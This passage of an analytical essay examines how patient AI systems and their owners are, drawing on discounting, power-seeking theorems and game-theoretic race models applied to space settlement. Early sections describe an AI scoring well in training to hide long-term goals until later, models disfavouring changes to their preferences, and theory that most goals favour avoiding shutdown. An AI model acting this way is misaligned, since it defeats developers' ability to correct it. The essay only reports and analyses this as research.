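The length of an episode can have the same effect. An episode is one run of the task, after which everything resets and nothing further counts. With no discounting and an episode of 120 steps, selling now earns 120 and building first earns 60. With 200 steps, selling now earns 200 and building first earns 300. Building first earns more only when an episode is longer than 150 steps. Developers often apply no discount when they train language models on a task, so the length of the task sets the horizon.

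Converting a per-step discount factor into a yearly one also requires knowing how long each step takes. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away is worth about half as much as an immediate one. That delay is just over a minute if each step takes a second, and almost six years if each takes a month.

These numbers determine only which behaviour training strengthens, so we can't infer the trained system's patience directly from them. If the factory system trains on episodes of 200 steps and learns to build machines first, its goal might be to sell as much as possible by step 200, to keep the factory productive for as long as it can, or just to follow its instructions. These goals produce the same behaviour in training because every run ends at step 200, but they would lead to different behaviour if the factory ran for a thousand years. We couldn't tell from the training record which goal the system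 had.

The link between discount factor and patience is tighter for a system that plans explicitly, by simulating the results of its possible actions and adding up the discounted rewards. Such a system uses its discount factor for every choice, so changing the factor changes how patiently it acts.

Short episodes may also fail to remove long-term goals that a system already has. If the system understood that low scores would lead its developers to change those goals, it would have a reason to score well and wait until after training to pursue them. This strategy makes sense only for a fairly patient system, since an impatient one would care little about what it could do after training. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences, especially their strongest ones, had reversed. They add that this doesn't show that current models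 actively resist such changes.

### Making a system short-sighted on purpose

A system that cared only about immediate results would have no reason to gather power for later use. Some safety researchers have therefore suggested training AI systems to be short-sighted. The simplest way is to set γ to zero, so that training rewards each action only for what happens next. However, the factory system would then never build a machine.

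An overseer, either a person or another AI system, can restore some of the lost ability by looking ahead and rewarding each action that seems likely to help later. The factory system would then build machines because the overseer approves of building them, not because of the sales that follow. But the overseer has to understand a plan to approve of it, so the system can't safely use plans the overseer can't understand. Customers also want agents that can finish long projects unaided, which gives developers a reason to train on longer tasks and reward final results.

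Short-sighted training also has the problem described in the previous section. A system rewarded only for immediate results might still learn a longer-term goal, as long as pursuing that goal never lowered its immediate reward.

### Human text, instructions and the risk of replacement

Language models start out by imitating human writing, in which people praise patience more than they practise it. An experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggests that models may learn the advice rather than the behaviour. People with a heroin addiction discount about twice as steeply as others on the 27-question test. When Qwen3-8B played such a person and reasoned before answering, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about building better habits. In one case it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, as practice in controlling its impulses. If goals learned from text work like this, AI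 systems could be more patient than the people who wrote the text.

AI systems might also be about equally patient. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect this is because the models' training text overlaps. They measured preferences across a broad range of outcomes, not time preference in particular. The threefold spread of rates in *EconEvals* suggests that any convergence on patience is far from complete.

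Developers and users can also choose a system's patience directly. In another *EconEvals* experiment, prompts specified the yearly interest rate the user wanted applied, from 1% to 20%. The 15 models tested made the choice consistent with that rate at least 94% of the time. A system that can apply any rate on request could serve a patient or an impatient owner equally well, and its default patience would matter only when the owner's instructions didn't specify a rate.

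Changing the default is harder but may be possible. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the internal activity of a version of Qwen3-4B represents time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. By adding a computed pattern to that activity, they raised the odds of the model preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse. The experiment covered only one small model, and a model may distinguish between time horizons without having preferences about them.

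What an AI system expects to happen to it could matter more than any of this. If developers retire half of all systems like it each year, a system that cares only about what it can do itself has a discount rate of 100% a year from that risk alone. Death seems to explain much less of the impatience of living things. According to *Why wait?*, mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those people and animals show. But an AI system that expects its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced and could plan far beyond its own retirement. Developers who give each new model different values may therefore make the current one less patient.

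### Would a farsighted system gather more resources?

Gathering resources, like building machines in the factory, takes effort now and brings benefits later. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that highly intelligent systems would tend to seek resources and power to achieve their goals. Researchers call this type of argument instrumental convergence, and it includes Bostrom's argument that resources are useful for almost any goal. Neither argument depends on the system enjoying power or resembling a human.

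Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed this idea mathematically. In their model, the world is a finite set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, and a goal assigns each state a number, called its reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, which means it always acts in the best way for its goal. Its power in a given state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward. A state from which the agent can choose between two dead ends has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

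They then compare two actions, one of which leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus further options. They prove that the action with more options is optimal for most goals. "Most" here means that if any goal's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the action with more options does at least as well in at least half of the shuffled versions. Being shut down usually leaves an agent with very few options, so the result implies that most goals favour avoiding it.

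A simple example shows how patience affects an agent's choices. An agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a hallway and then a single room, where the agent must stay forever. The other leads to a hallway and then nine rooms, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. Every hallway and room has a random reward. If the discount factor γ is zero, the agent compares only the hallways and picks each door half the time. If γ is close to 1, the final room matters almost exclusively, so the agent picks the second door about 90% of the time, because nine of the ten rooms are behind it.

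If the hallways have no rewards and the second one is 100 steps longer, the example becomes a crude model of distant resources. An agent with a γ very close to 1 still picks the nine rooms 90% of the time, but this falls to 81% at 0.999 and 33% at 0.99. Turner and colleagues' theorem that agents head for larger sets of final states applies to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, which amounts to not discounting. For agents that do discount, their results require the extra options to be available without extra delay, a condition that distant galaxies don't meet.

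The most common objection to the theorem is that it concerns optimal policies, while trained systems are far from optimal and may act on habits instead of pursuing any reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave trained systems for later work. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to policies that fall short of optimal by a limited amount, but this doesn't address systems that aren't maximising anything.

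It is also unclear what we can infer from counting goals about the goals that training will produce. Developers don't assign rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues point out that under some distributions of goals, the dead end offers the agent the most power. The theorem also assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the world, not on how the agent reached it. An agent that cared about keeping its promises or respecting other people's property could reject the door with more options because of what it would have to do to open it.

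The little evidence from language models is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues scored a range of outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave them power without force, and this preference didn't change with scale. More capable models tended to dislike gaining power by force, with some exceptions. These are stated preferences, so they have the same weaknesses as the choices about money. If they carried over to space, an AI with these preferences would like to settle empty star systems but be reluctant to take occupied ones.

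## How patient are the people, companies and states that AI would empower?

An AI system that uses whatever discount rate its owner requests is only as patient as that owner. There is far more evidence about the patience of the likely owners than about that of AI systems, but most of it also concerns delays of months or years.

### People

Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, pooled 927 estimates from 56 studies, mostly experiments with money, and found an average discount rate of 80% a year. They suspect that researchers tend to discard estimates near or below zero as implausible but keep very high ones that are just as unreliable. Correcting for this lowers the average to 33%, and some methods of correction give figures as low as 15%. Even at 33%, a good received in ten years is worth 6% as much as the same good today.

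Some of this impatience may come from a shortage of cash. Someone who can't borrow cheaply might take $100 today over $130 next year without caring any less about next year. Matousek and colleagues found results that fit this explanation, and also found that laboratory experiments and student volunteers produce higher discount rates than field experiments and broader samples.

Home buyers look much more patient. In England, Wales and Singapore, people can buy a home forever (a freehold) or for a fixed term (a leasehold), often of 99 or 999 years. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2014) found that homes with 100-year leases sell for 10% to 15% less than otherwise identical freeholds. That gap is what buyers pay for everything after the first century. If rents grow at a rate *g* and buyers discount at a constant rate *r*, the share of a home's value that lies beyond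 *T* years is e^(−(*r*−*g*)*T*). Returns on housing are typically 7% to 9% a year after inflation, and rents grow by about 0.5%. Even if returns were only 6.5% and rents grew by as much as 2%, only about 1% of the value would lie beyond a century. The actual gap implies that buyers discount rents more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

Fesselmeyer, Liu and Salvo (2022), in *Declining discount rates in Singapore's market for privately developed apartments*, estimated that discount rates fall to between 0.5% and 1.5% by year 400. Giglio and colleagues found that leases with more than 700 years left cost the same as freeholds, but according to the National University of Singapore, Fesselmeyer and colleagues found that freeholds cost 3% to 5% more than 999-year leases.

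Buyers could pay these prices without caring about the year 2500. Someone who plans to move in ten years still gains from a long lease because it raises the resale price. Secure property that owners can sell therefore makes short-lived people act as if they were patient, but nobody yet has secure, sellable ownership of a star.

Patience also varies widely between people. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. They asked people to choose between money today and more money in a year, and to rate their own willingness to wait. Many of the most patient populations were in Europe and the English-speaking world, but patience varied more within countries than between them. Who controls powerful AI within a country may therefore matter more than which country has it.

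### Companies, governments and their leaders

Companies often set a hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return at which they will approve an investment. In the early 1990s, the economists James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed chief executives of large American companies and found an average hurdle rate of about 12% after inflation. Part of that rate probably compensates for risk and overoptimistic proposals, so it overstates the companies' impatience.

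Governments use lower rates. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets 3.5% for the first 30 years of a public project. Two percentage points of this reflect expected growth, one allows for catastrophes and similar risks, and only half a point is pure time preference. The rate falls to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75 because the right rate is uncertain, and the standard schedule ends at year 125. For projects that last more than 50 years, officials must also repeat the calculation without pure time preference. Even without it, a benefit in year 300 keeps only 0.35% of its value. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommended starting at 3% and setting no rate beyond year 125.

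American discount rates have changed with the presidency. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced rates of 3% and 7% for judging regulations with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office withdrew the new guidance in February 2025, less than a year after it first took effect, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A benefit due in a century is worth 120 times as much today at 2% as at 7%.

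Economists who study discounting mostly recommend low rates. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed them and found a median recommended discount rate of 2% for long-term public projects. For pure time preference, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the most common answer was zero. About 38% of the experts chose a pure time preference rate between zero and 0.1%. These were recommendations for governments, so they are weak evidence of how patient the experts are in their own lives.

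The table applies these rates to two trips at a tenth of light speed, assuming the probes leave at once.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Value kept after 42 years (Proxima Centauri) | Value kept after 1,000 years (a star 100 light years away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in experiments | 33% | 0.0006% | Effectively none |
| Large American companies | 12% | 0.9% | Effectively none |
| US regulation, higher rate | 7% | 6% | Effectively none |
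| British government | 3.5%, then 3% | 25% | No standard rate |
| Economists' median for public projects | 2% | 44% | One part in 400 million |
| Economists' median for pure time preference | 0.5% | 81% | 0.7% |

Other galaxies would not be worth settling at any of these discount rates, which are all far above the roughly 0.001% at which Andromeda would be worth as much as one Sun.

Civil servants use official discount rates to compare projects, but politicians can ignore the results. A probe launched towards Proxima on an American president's first day in office couldn't send back data from there within two full terms, even if it travelled at light speed. Unelected rulers may look further ahead, but only if they feel secure. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that an autocrat who expects to rule for a long time has reason to build up the country's economy, while one who expects to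 fall soon has reason to seize what he can. His argument rests on incentives, and rulers rarely take part in experiments that could measure their patience directly.

### How advanced AI could change their patience

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid medical progress could greatly extend healthy life. Someone who expects to live another 40 years faces an average risk of death of about 2.5% a year, and someone who expects another 1,000 years faces about 0.1%. Longer lives would therefore lower the discount rate by up to 2.4 percentage points for people who discount because they may not live to enjoy a benefit. That would hardly matter to someone who discounts at 33%, but it would take someone from 3% to 0.6%, which makes the light-speed expansion 125 times as valuable. The direction of this effect is plausible, but the size is a guess. Falk and colleagues found that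 patience changes with age in different ways in richer and poorer countries, so there is no simple trend to extend to people who live for centuries.

Greater wealth would probably also make people more patient, since some people take money early because they are short of cash. People in richer countries are more patient in the survey by Falk and colleagues, and the link is strong. However, patient people save more and stay in education longer, so patience may be causing the wealth.

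Greater wealth could also shift spending towards space settlement without changing anyone's discount rate. Suppose a ruler who discounts at 5% a year is considering a probe that will take a century to arrive. The ruler values its benefits at about 1/130 of what they would be worth today. If the value of an extra dollar spent at home is inversely proportional to the ruler's wealth, becoming 130 times richer offsets this discounting. This works only if the value the ruler places on settling space doesn't fall with wealth in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that abundance could instead make decision-makers care less about getting a slightly larger share, which would weaken their motive to race.

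Fast growth would have the opposite effect, at least for a while. The same paper argues that robots building robots could double industrial output every few years or even months. In the British formula, consumption growth of 20% a year would raise the discount rate from 3.5% to 21.5%, because people would expect to be much richer soon. But growth like that can't last. If it continued for ten years and then all growth stopped, the rate would fall to 1.5%, and a good due in 200 years would be worth 0.84% as much as the same good today, compared with 0.10% at a steady 3.5%. The later good would keep more of its value because the boom would make people six times richer, while two centuries of growth at 2% would make them 52 times richer.

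During the boom, an investor would also rather build factories than probes. If output doubles every year, waiting ten years makes a probe of fixed cost about 1,000 times cheaper as a share of output. So high returns are a reason to delay a launch by years, but not by centuries. Standard theory links growth to discount rates, but economists don't follow it closely in practice. In the survey by Drupp and colleagues, economists whose growth term was one percentage point higher recommended a discount rate only 0.15 points higher on average. For an actor with linear values, the growth term is zero, and only the returns on other investments matter.

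AI trustees could help people who make long-term plans and then put them off. Cheung, Tymula and Wang, in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimated that people mark down everything that isn't immediate by about 6% for money and 25% for other rewards, in addition to ordinary discounting. Suppose launching a probe takes effort worth 8 and brings later benefits worth 10. With a 25% markdown, the benefits feel like 7.5 today, which is less than the effort, so the person waits. A year ahead, the effort is marked down too, to 6, so the person sincerely plans to launch next year. But when next year comes, the effort is immediate and the person delays again. Someone who hands the job to an AI trustee now, with no right to cancel, can prevent that delay. The evidence for this bias is good, but nobody has tested whether an AI trustee would keep to a plan for decades.

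Another reason to discount the future is that successors may abandon a plan, and institutions that could keep their goals fixed would remove it. A plan with a 2% chance of being abandoned each year has about a 13% chance of surviving a century, compared with 99% if the yearly chance is 0.01%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could make such stability possible, because a regime could store and copy the values of its AI officials exactly, much as religions have preserved their scriptures. It also suggests that AI systems could enforce treaties indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. The technology for this doesn't exist yet, and the short life of the American 2% discount rate shows how far present institutions are from such stability. Fixed goals would also preserve impatience, so a regime that cared only about the present generation would keep neglecting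 space settlement for as long as it lasted. A loyal automated army would make a ruler more patient in a more direct way, since a ruler who no longer fears a coup has less reason to grab what he can.

### Why an impatient actor might launch early anyway

An actor needs very little patience to send probes to another star if launching them takes little enough energy. Proxima would then be worth the trip to an actor that discounts at 10% a year, and could be even at 33%, the rate of the typical subject in a money experiment. At 33%, with a 42-year wait, owning Proxima forever is worth about ten minutes of its output today. That equals about one second of the Sun's output, since Proxima gives off roughly 1/600 as much energy. By the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that much energy could accelerate more than 100 million one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed. The estimate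 leaves out designing the probes, building them and slowing them down at the other end. Even so, an actor as impatient as the typical subject would have a reason to launch if it wanted energy for its own sake and already had the technology.

An impatient company could develop that technology for other reasons. The paper predicts that robotic spacecraft will start harvesting the solar system once this becomes profitable, and that interstellar settlement will become feasible soon afterwards. A company that mines asteroids for returns within ten years would already have paid for much of the equipment that interstellar probes need.

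States may also launch for prestige. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he wasn't that interested in space, and that the Moon landing mattered because of the contest with the Soviet Union. Even if he had served two full terms, he would have left office six months before the landing. He could enjoy only the announcement and the progress while in office, and an interstellar launch would offer a leader the same.

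Fear of a rival is a stronger motive for claiming resources in the solar system than for settling other stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Russia's territory grew 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still helps make it powerful. A state or company that claimed the solar system's resources first could come to dominate the others in a similar way, but without fighting. Even a leader who thought only ten years ahead would have reason to prevent that. The same leader would have little to fear from a rival's probe sent to another star, because nothing it built there could threaten Earth for decades.

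Finally, a group can launch probes even if most of its members aren't patient. Because patience varies so much within countries, any large state or company probably includes some people who care about the distant future, and one of them could be a founder or a rich donor. If probes become cheap and can copy themselves, one such person might be able to start settling the galaxy with private money, unless the others cared enough to prevent it.

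## Does patience make a race between rivals more intense?

Deciding when to launch a probe is harder if someone else might launch first. A patient actor gains more than an impatient one from winning distant resources, but it also loses more from a feud that lasts for centuries. In models by economists and political scientists, patience tends to encourage restraint when the loser of a contest can retaliate later, and fighting when it can't.

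### Why repeated contests can stay peaceful

Suppose two rivals decide every year whether to hold back or grab extra resources. If both hold back, each gets 3 that year. If both grab, they get in each other's way and each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each rival gets more by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab and end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

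Over many years, the rivals can do better by threatening each other. Each holds back until the other grabs, and grabs every year after that. An actor that grabs first gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. If its discount factor is δ per year, those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so grabbing first is worthwhile only if δ is below 1/2. Any actor that discounts at less than 100% a year therefore holds back. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this effect of later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future".

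Game theorists have proved many general results about repeated games, called folk theorems. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) explains that when players care a lot about the future, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing its strategy alone. Patience therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the example above, grabbing every year is also an equilibrium, however patient the rivals are.

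In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had volunteers play prisoner's dilemmas in which a random draw after each round decided whether the pair would play again. The chance of another round stood in for patience, since players should give less weight to a round that may never happen. They cooperated significantly more when that chance was higher, roughly as theory predicts.

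The main difficulty with claims in space is how long it takes to catch a cheat. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, showed that whether rivals can enforce an agreement depends on the discount rate multiplied by the delay before they can detect and answer a violation. In the example, a cheat collects 5 a year until its rival responds. Peace lasts only if rivals value a benefit that arrives after that delay at least half as much as the same benefit now.

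| Delay before the rival can respond | Highest yearly discount rate at which peace holds |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 10 years | 7% |
| 100 years | 0.7% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% |
| 2.5 million years (news from Andromeda) | 0.00003% |

Patience still helps in every row of the table, but an actor patient enough to keep a treaty on Earth could easily be too impatient to keep one about another galaxy.

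### When one victory lasts

The threat of retaliation also works only if the victim stays strong enough to carry it out. If winning today makes an actor stronger for good, patience makes the rivalry more intense. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models such a conflict over time. In the model, rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, when they start with more resources and when fighting is more effective. Resources could grow a great deal on a frontier with billions of unclaimed stars.

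Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that rivals may fight even when they know everything about each other. Many theories of war assume instead that someone has misjudged the other side's strength or intentions. Doing better than an opponent today makes it easier to do better tomorrow, so the rewards of winning compound. An actor that compromises gets a share of what is available now but gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

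McBride and Skaperdas (2009) reduced the argument to a simple model in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*. Two rivals compete for an income that arrives every year, and neither trusts the other enough to disarm. They can share the income and keep paying for arms, or fight once. A fight destroys part of that year's income, but the winner keeps everything afterward and no longer needs arms.

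Suppose the income is 100 a year, each side spends 1 a year on arms, and a war would destroy 80. Peace costs the two sides together 2 a year in future arms spending, which has a present value of 40 at a discount rate of 5%. That is less than the damage from a war, so they can find a settlement that suits both. At 1%, the same arms spending has a present value of 200, and no settlement can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. They switch from peace to war when the discount rate falls below 2.5%.

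Patience can also make an armed peace more expensive. In one version of McBride and Skaperdas's model, the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, and war destroys half of one period's income. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 per period more than doubled the rivals' arms spending.

They then tested the basic model on 72 students in Los Angeles. Pairs of students competed for 100 points a round, and each paid a fee of 30 to take part. If both chose to split the points, each made 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random and destroyed 30 of the points. The winner made 40 points in that round and 100 in every later one, while the loser lost 30 points and then got nothing. Each student made one choice per match, which applied to every round.

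| Chance of another round | Average total from splitting | Average total from flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 |

Students flipped much more often when there might be another round. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both nonzero chances of another round than at zero, and another eight fitted a looser version of the prediction. Five never flipped and three always did. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.75 made a clear difference in only one of the three sessions, although the average gain from flipping was 15 points at 0.5 and 75 at 0.75. The students seem to have cared more about whether the game might continue than about how long it was likely to last.

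In Dal Bó's earlier experiment, which used the same three chances of another round, volunteers cooperated more when another round was more likely. The results differ because players in a prisoner's dilemma can punish each other in the next round and the losers of a flip can't. The flipping experiment shows that most people notice a lasting advantage when the rules offer one, but not how often real rivals are in that position.

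Real wars rarely eliminate the loser. If the loser recovers, the winner has to pay for arms again and gains much less from the war. McBride and Skaperdas reply that the result also holds when eliminating a rival takes a series of small victories. They point to the end of the Second World War, when the Allies, having seen Germany recover after the First, insisted on defeating Germany and Japan completely instead of settling.

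### Why distant claims are hard to punish

A claim to a distant star looks more like a flip than a round of the prisoner's dilemma. The victim may not learn of the claim for centuries. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, the victim can't evict the settlers even after finding out. Each star can also be claimed first only once, so the victim can't win the same star in the next round.

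The victim could still retaliate at home. Suppose two rivals with linear values agree to share the Sun and the nearby stars equally, but one secretly sends probes to all the stars. The other then seizes the cheat's half of the Sun. With the slower probes in the earlier table, the stars are worth 61 Suns at a discount rate of 1% and 0.07 Suns at 5%. A cheat that discounts at 1% therefore gains about 30 Suns and loses half a Sun. At 5%, it gains only 0.035 Suns for the same loss. The threat deters the impatient actor but not the patient one, which is the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma.

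The models of lasting advantage therefore fit distant claims better than the folk theorems do, at least once the probes have left. Before launch, the rivals live close together and depend on the same planets. They may be able to watch each other's factories and launch sites, and can respond within days by destroying equipment or cutting off trade. Patience could then support an agreement not to launch if neither side can build probes in secret, though a one-kilogram probe might be very hard to find.

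Repeated contests could also return at the frontier. Two settlements five light years apart would learn of each other's actions after five years, and each could threaten to compete harder for the next few stars. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay still allows peace at discount rates of up to 7%. But such threats work only while the two settlements are roughly equal in strength, because one that pulls far enough ahead has little to fear from retaliation.

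McBride and Skaperdas also note that people who value the future highly have more reason to pay for courts and other institutions that enforce agreements. Patience is dangerous in their model, which assumes that no such institutions exist, but it might lead people to create them and so remove the danger.

### Patient rivals may argue for longer

Even if rivals could enforce an agreement, they would first have to agree on its terms. Fearon argued that patience makes this harder, because the terms will apply for a long time and each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

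In his model, two states know of two possible deals. One is better for the first state and the other for the second, but both states prefer either deal to none. Each state holds out for its favourite until one gives in. Let *s* be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, when the total yearly benefit to share is 1. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what each state loses per year without an agreement. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the average delay is:

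*s* / (*r*(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *s*))

Suppose that *s* is 1 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. The average delay is then one year at a discount rate of 10%, ten years at 1% and 100 years at 0.1%. These delays occur in the model's slower equilibria. The model also has faster equilibria in which one side may give in immediately.

The longer delays do no extra harm as the rivals themselves value it. In this example, waiting reduces the total gain from agreement by about 9% at any discount rate, because more patient actors mind each year of waiting less. But the calculation assumes that the benefits will still be there when the rivals agree, and if they race while they negotiate, there may be nothing left to divide.

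A deadline could help rivals reach a deal. In Fearon's model, they do so sooner if the gains from cooperation will be available only for a limited time. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out. An approaching launch date might have the same effect, but it might not, since negotiators in the later Uruguay Round let three such deadlines pass.

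Fearon's result depends heavily on there being only two possible deals. When two fully informed parties can divide the benefits in any proportion, standard bargaining models predict that they will agree immediately, however patient they are. Delays can still occur if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal. Space is easy to divide in many ways, such as by direction or by galaxy, so the rivals would be less likely to reach a deadlock over two options, though they might still bluff about how ready they were to launch.

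### A contest for a second galaxy

Rivals might never fight or negotiate at all, and simply spend more and more on probes. In 2026, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a toy model of such a contest. Two actors each own half of one galaxy and can spend part of it to compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A ends up with:

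0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

A should keep spending until one more unit wins exactly one more unit of the second galaxy, which happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B faces the same choice, so both spend the same amount, 0.25 of a galaxy each, which is half of what they own. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 of a galaxy each. If they had agreed to split it without spending anything, they would have finished with 1 each.

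Wei Dai's model has no discounting, but one can add it by multiplying the value of the second galaxy by a discount factor *d*. Two equally patient rivals then spend *d*/4 each. If their discount factors differ, they spend in proportion to those factors, so an actor whose discount factor is ten times its rival's spends ten times as much.

| Discount factors of A and B | Spending by A and B | Shares of the second galaxy |
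|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% and 50% |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.083 and 0.008 | 91% and 9% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.025 and 0.025 | 50% and 50% |

The patient actor in the middle row wins nearly everything while spending a third of what it would against an equally patient rival. Its opponent cares so little about the second galaxy that it barely competes. In this model, rivals therefore spend heavily on a race only if at least two of them are patient.

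Competing for a real galaxy requires extreme patience. Even at light speed, a discount factor of 0.1 for a trip to Andromeda corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.00009% a year. For a 42-year trip to Proxima Centauri, the same factor corresponds to a rate of about 5.6% a year. Actors far too impatient to compete for Andromeda could therefore still compete hard for the nearest stars.

Total spending also rises with the number of rivals. Among *n* equally patient actors, it is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the discounted prize, which is half the prize's value for two actors and 90% for ten. Unequal wealth lowers total spending. If one of two patient rivals owns only 0.1 of a galaxy, it spends all of that, and the richer one needs to spend only about 0.22 to win 68% of the prize, so total spending falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

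A bigger prize makes the race look more desperate, but it can make the waste less important. If the same two patient actors compete for 100 galaxies instead of one, each spends everything it has. Together they use up the one galaxy they own and gain 100, so the race wastes only about 1% of the total. Spending half of what an actor owns is a serious loss only when the prize is about as large as what it already has.

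The model also assumes that each actor gets no value from its rival's share. Suppose instead that A and B want similar things, and each values a galaxy the other holds at 80% of one it holds itself. Only the remaining 20% is worth competing for, so two patient actors would spend 0.05 each instead of 0.25. Patience therefore makes a race more intense only to the extent that the rivals disagree about what to do with the galaxies.

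The biggest assumption is that spending more always wins more territory, which may be false once probes travel close to the speed of light.

### Settling too early

A race can also waste resources by leading people to claim things before doing so is worthwhile. *The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) makes this criticism of American homesteading, which gave public land to those who settled it. *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) models the problem.

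Suppose that claiming a plot of land costs *K*, and that the land then produces a yearly return forever. The return it can produce grows at a rate *g* because demand for land is rising, and everyone discounts at a higher rate *r*. If a claimant with no rivals waits a year, it loses that year's return but saves a year's interest on the cost, which is *rK*. It should therefore claim when the yearly return reaches *rK*.

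With rivals, anyone who waits that long will lose the land. Each tries to claim just before the others, which pushes the date earlier until the land is worth only what it costs to claim, *K*. A return that grows at *g* forever is worth the current return divided by (*r* − *g*), so racers claim when the yearly return reaches (*r* − *g*)*K*, which is ln(*r*/(*r* − *g*))/*g* years too early.

The table assumes a claiming cost of 100 and growth of 3% a year. The last column shows what the claim would be worth, net of that cost, to a single claimant who waited for the best date.

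| Discount rate | Yearly return at the best date | Yearly return when racers claim | Years too early | Net value at the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 12 | 43 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 31 | 150 |
| 3.5% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 65 | 600 |

Racers with identical costs lose the entire net value, so the waste grows as they become more patient. Intuitively, patient racers give more weight to the high returns of the distant future, so they accept more years of poor returns to secure them.

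As in the contest for a galaxy, an impatient rival puts little pressure on a patient actor, which can wait for its own best date and still arrive first. An actor that discounts at 5% would ideally claim when the yearly return reaches 5, while a rival that discounts at 10% won't claim until the return reaches 7, even in a race.

An actor with much lower costs than its rivals doesn't have to hurry either. Suppose two actors both discount at 5%, but one can claim the land for 50 and the other for 100. The lower-cost actor only has to move just before its rival would, which is seven years before its own best date, compared with 31 years if their costs were equal. If its cost is 40 or less, it can wait until its best date. At a discount rate of 3.5%, its cost would have to be 14 or less. The more patient the rivals are, the larger the cost advantage one of them needs before it can wait that long.

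Secrecy removes some of this protection. Lueck and Miceli note that if everyone knows everyone else's abilities, only the actor with the lowest cost has a reason to enter, so there is no race. A space programme that hides its progress could therefore cause a race that an open one would have prevented. But rivals who can see a better design may copy it, which would make their costs equal again and give them an equal incentive to rush.

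The Oklahoma land rushes, in which thousands of people raced to claim plots, provide some evidence of this behaviour. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* used records of more than 73,000 claims from five rushes and a lottery, and found that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier. That fits the idea that racers use up some of the extra value of a better prize in trying to win it.

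Economists disagree about how much value such races have destroyed. Lueck and Miceli cite studies of homesteading, mining, patents and radio frequencies that found little waste. Early settlement may also have benefits that the model omits. One defence of homesteading is that settlers helped the United States hold territory that others might have taken by force. An early outpost near another star could be worth more than its output if it made the claim more secure.

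The model also fits space imperfectly. It assumes that returns grow, which gives the racers a reason to wait, but the main reason to delay a probe may be that later designs will be cheaper or faster. The model also works only if returns grow more slowly than the discount rate. An actor with a discount rate of 1% would put an infinite value on land whose returns grew at 3% forever, so for very patient actors the result depends on when growth stops.

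Some races are wasteful because of the rules for making a claim. Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, compare the Homestead Act of 1862 with the claims clubs formed by settlers who arrived before the government had opened the land. The clubs registered members' claims and settled disputes without requiring unnecessary improvements. The Act required five years' residence to claim 160 acres. To claim land under the Act and its later versions, settlers planted trees where they made no sense and ploughed land better suited to grazing.

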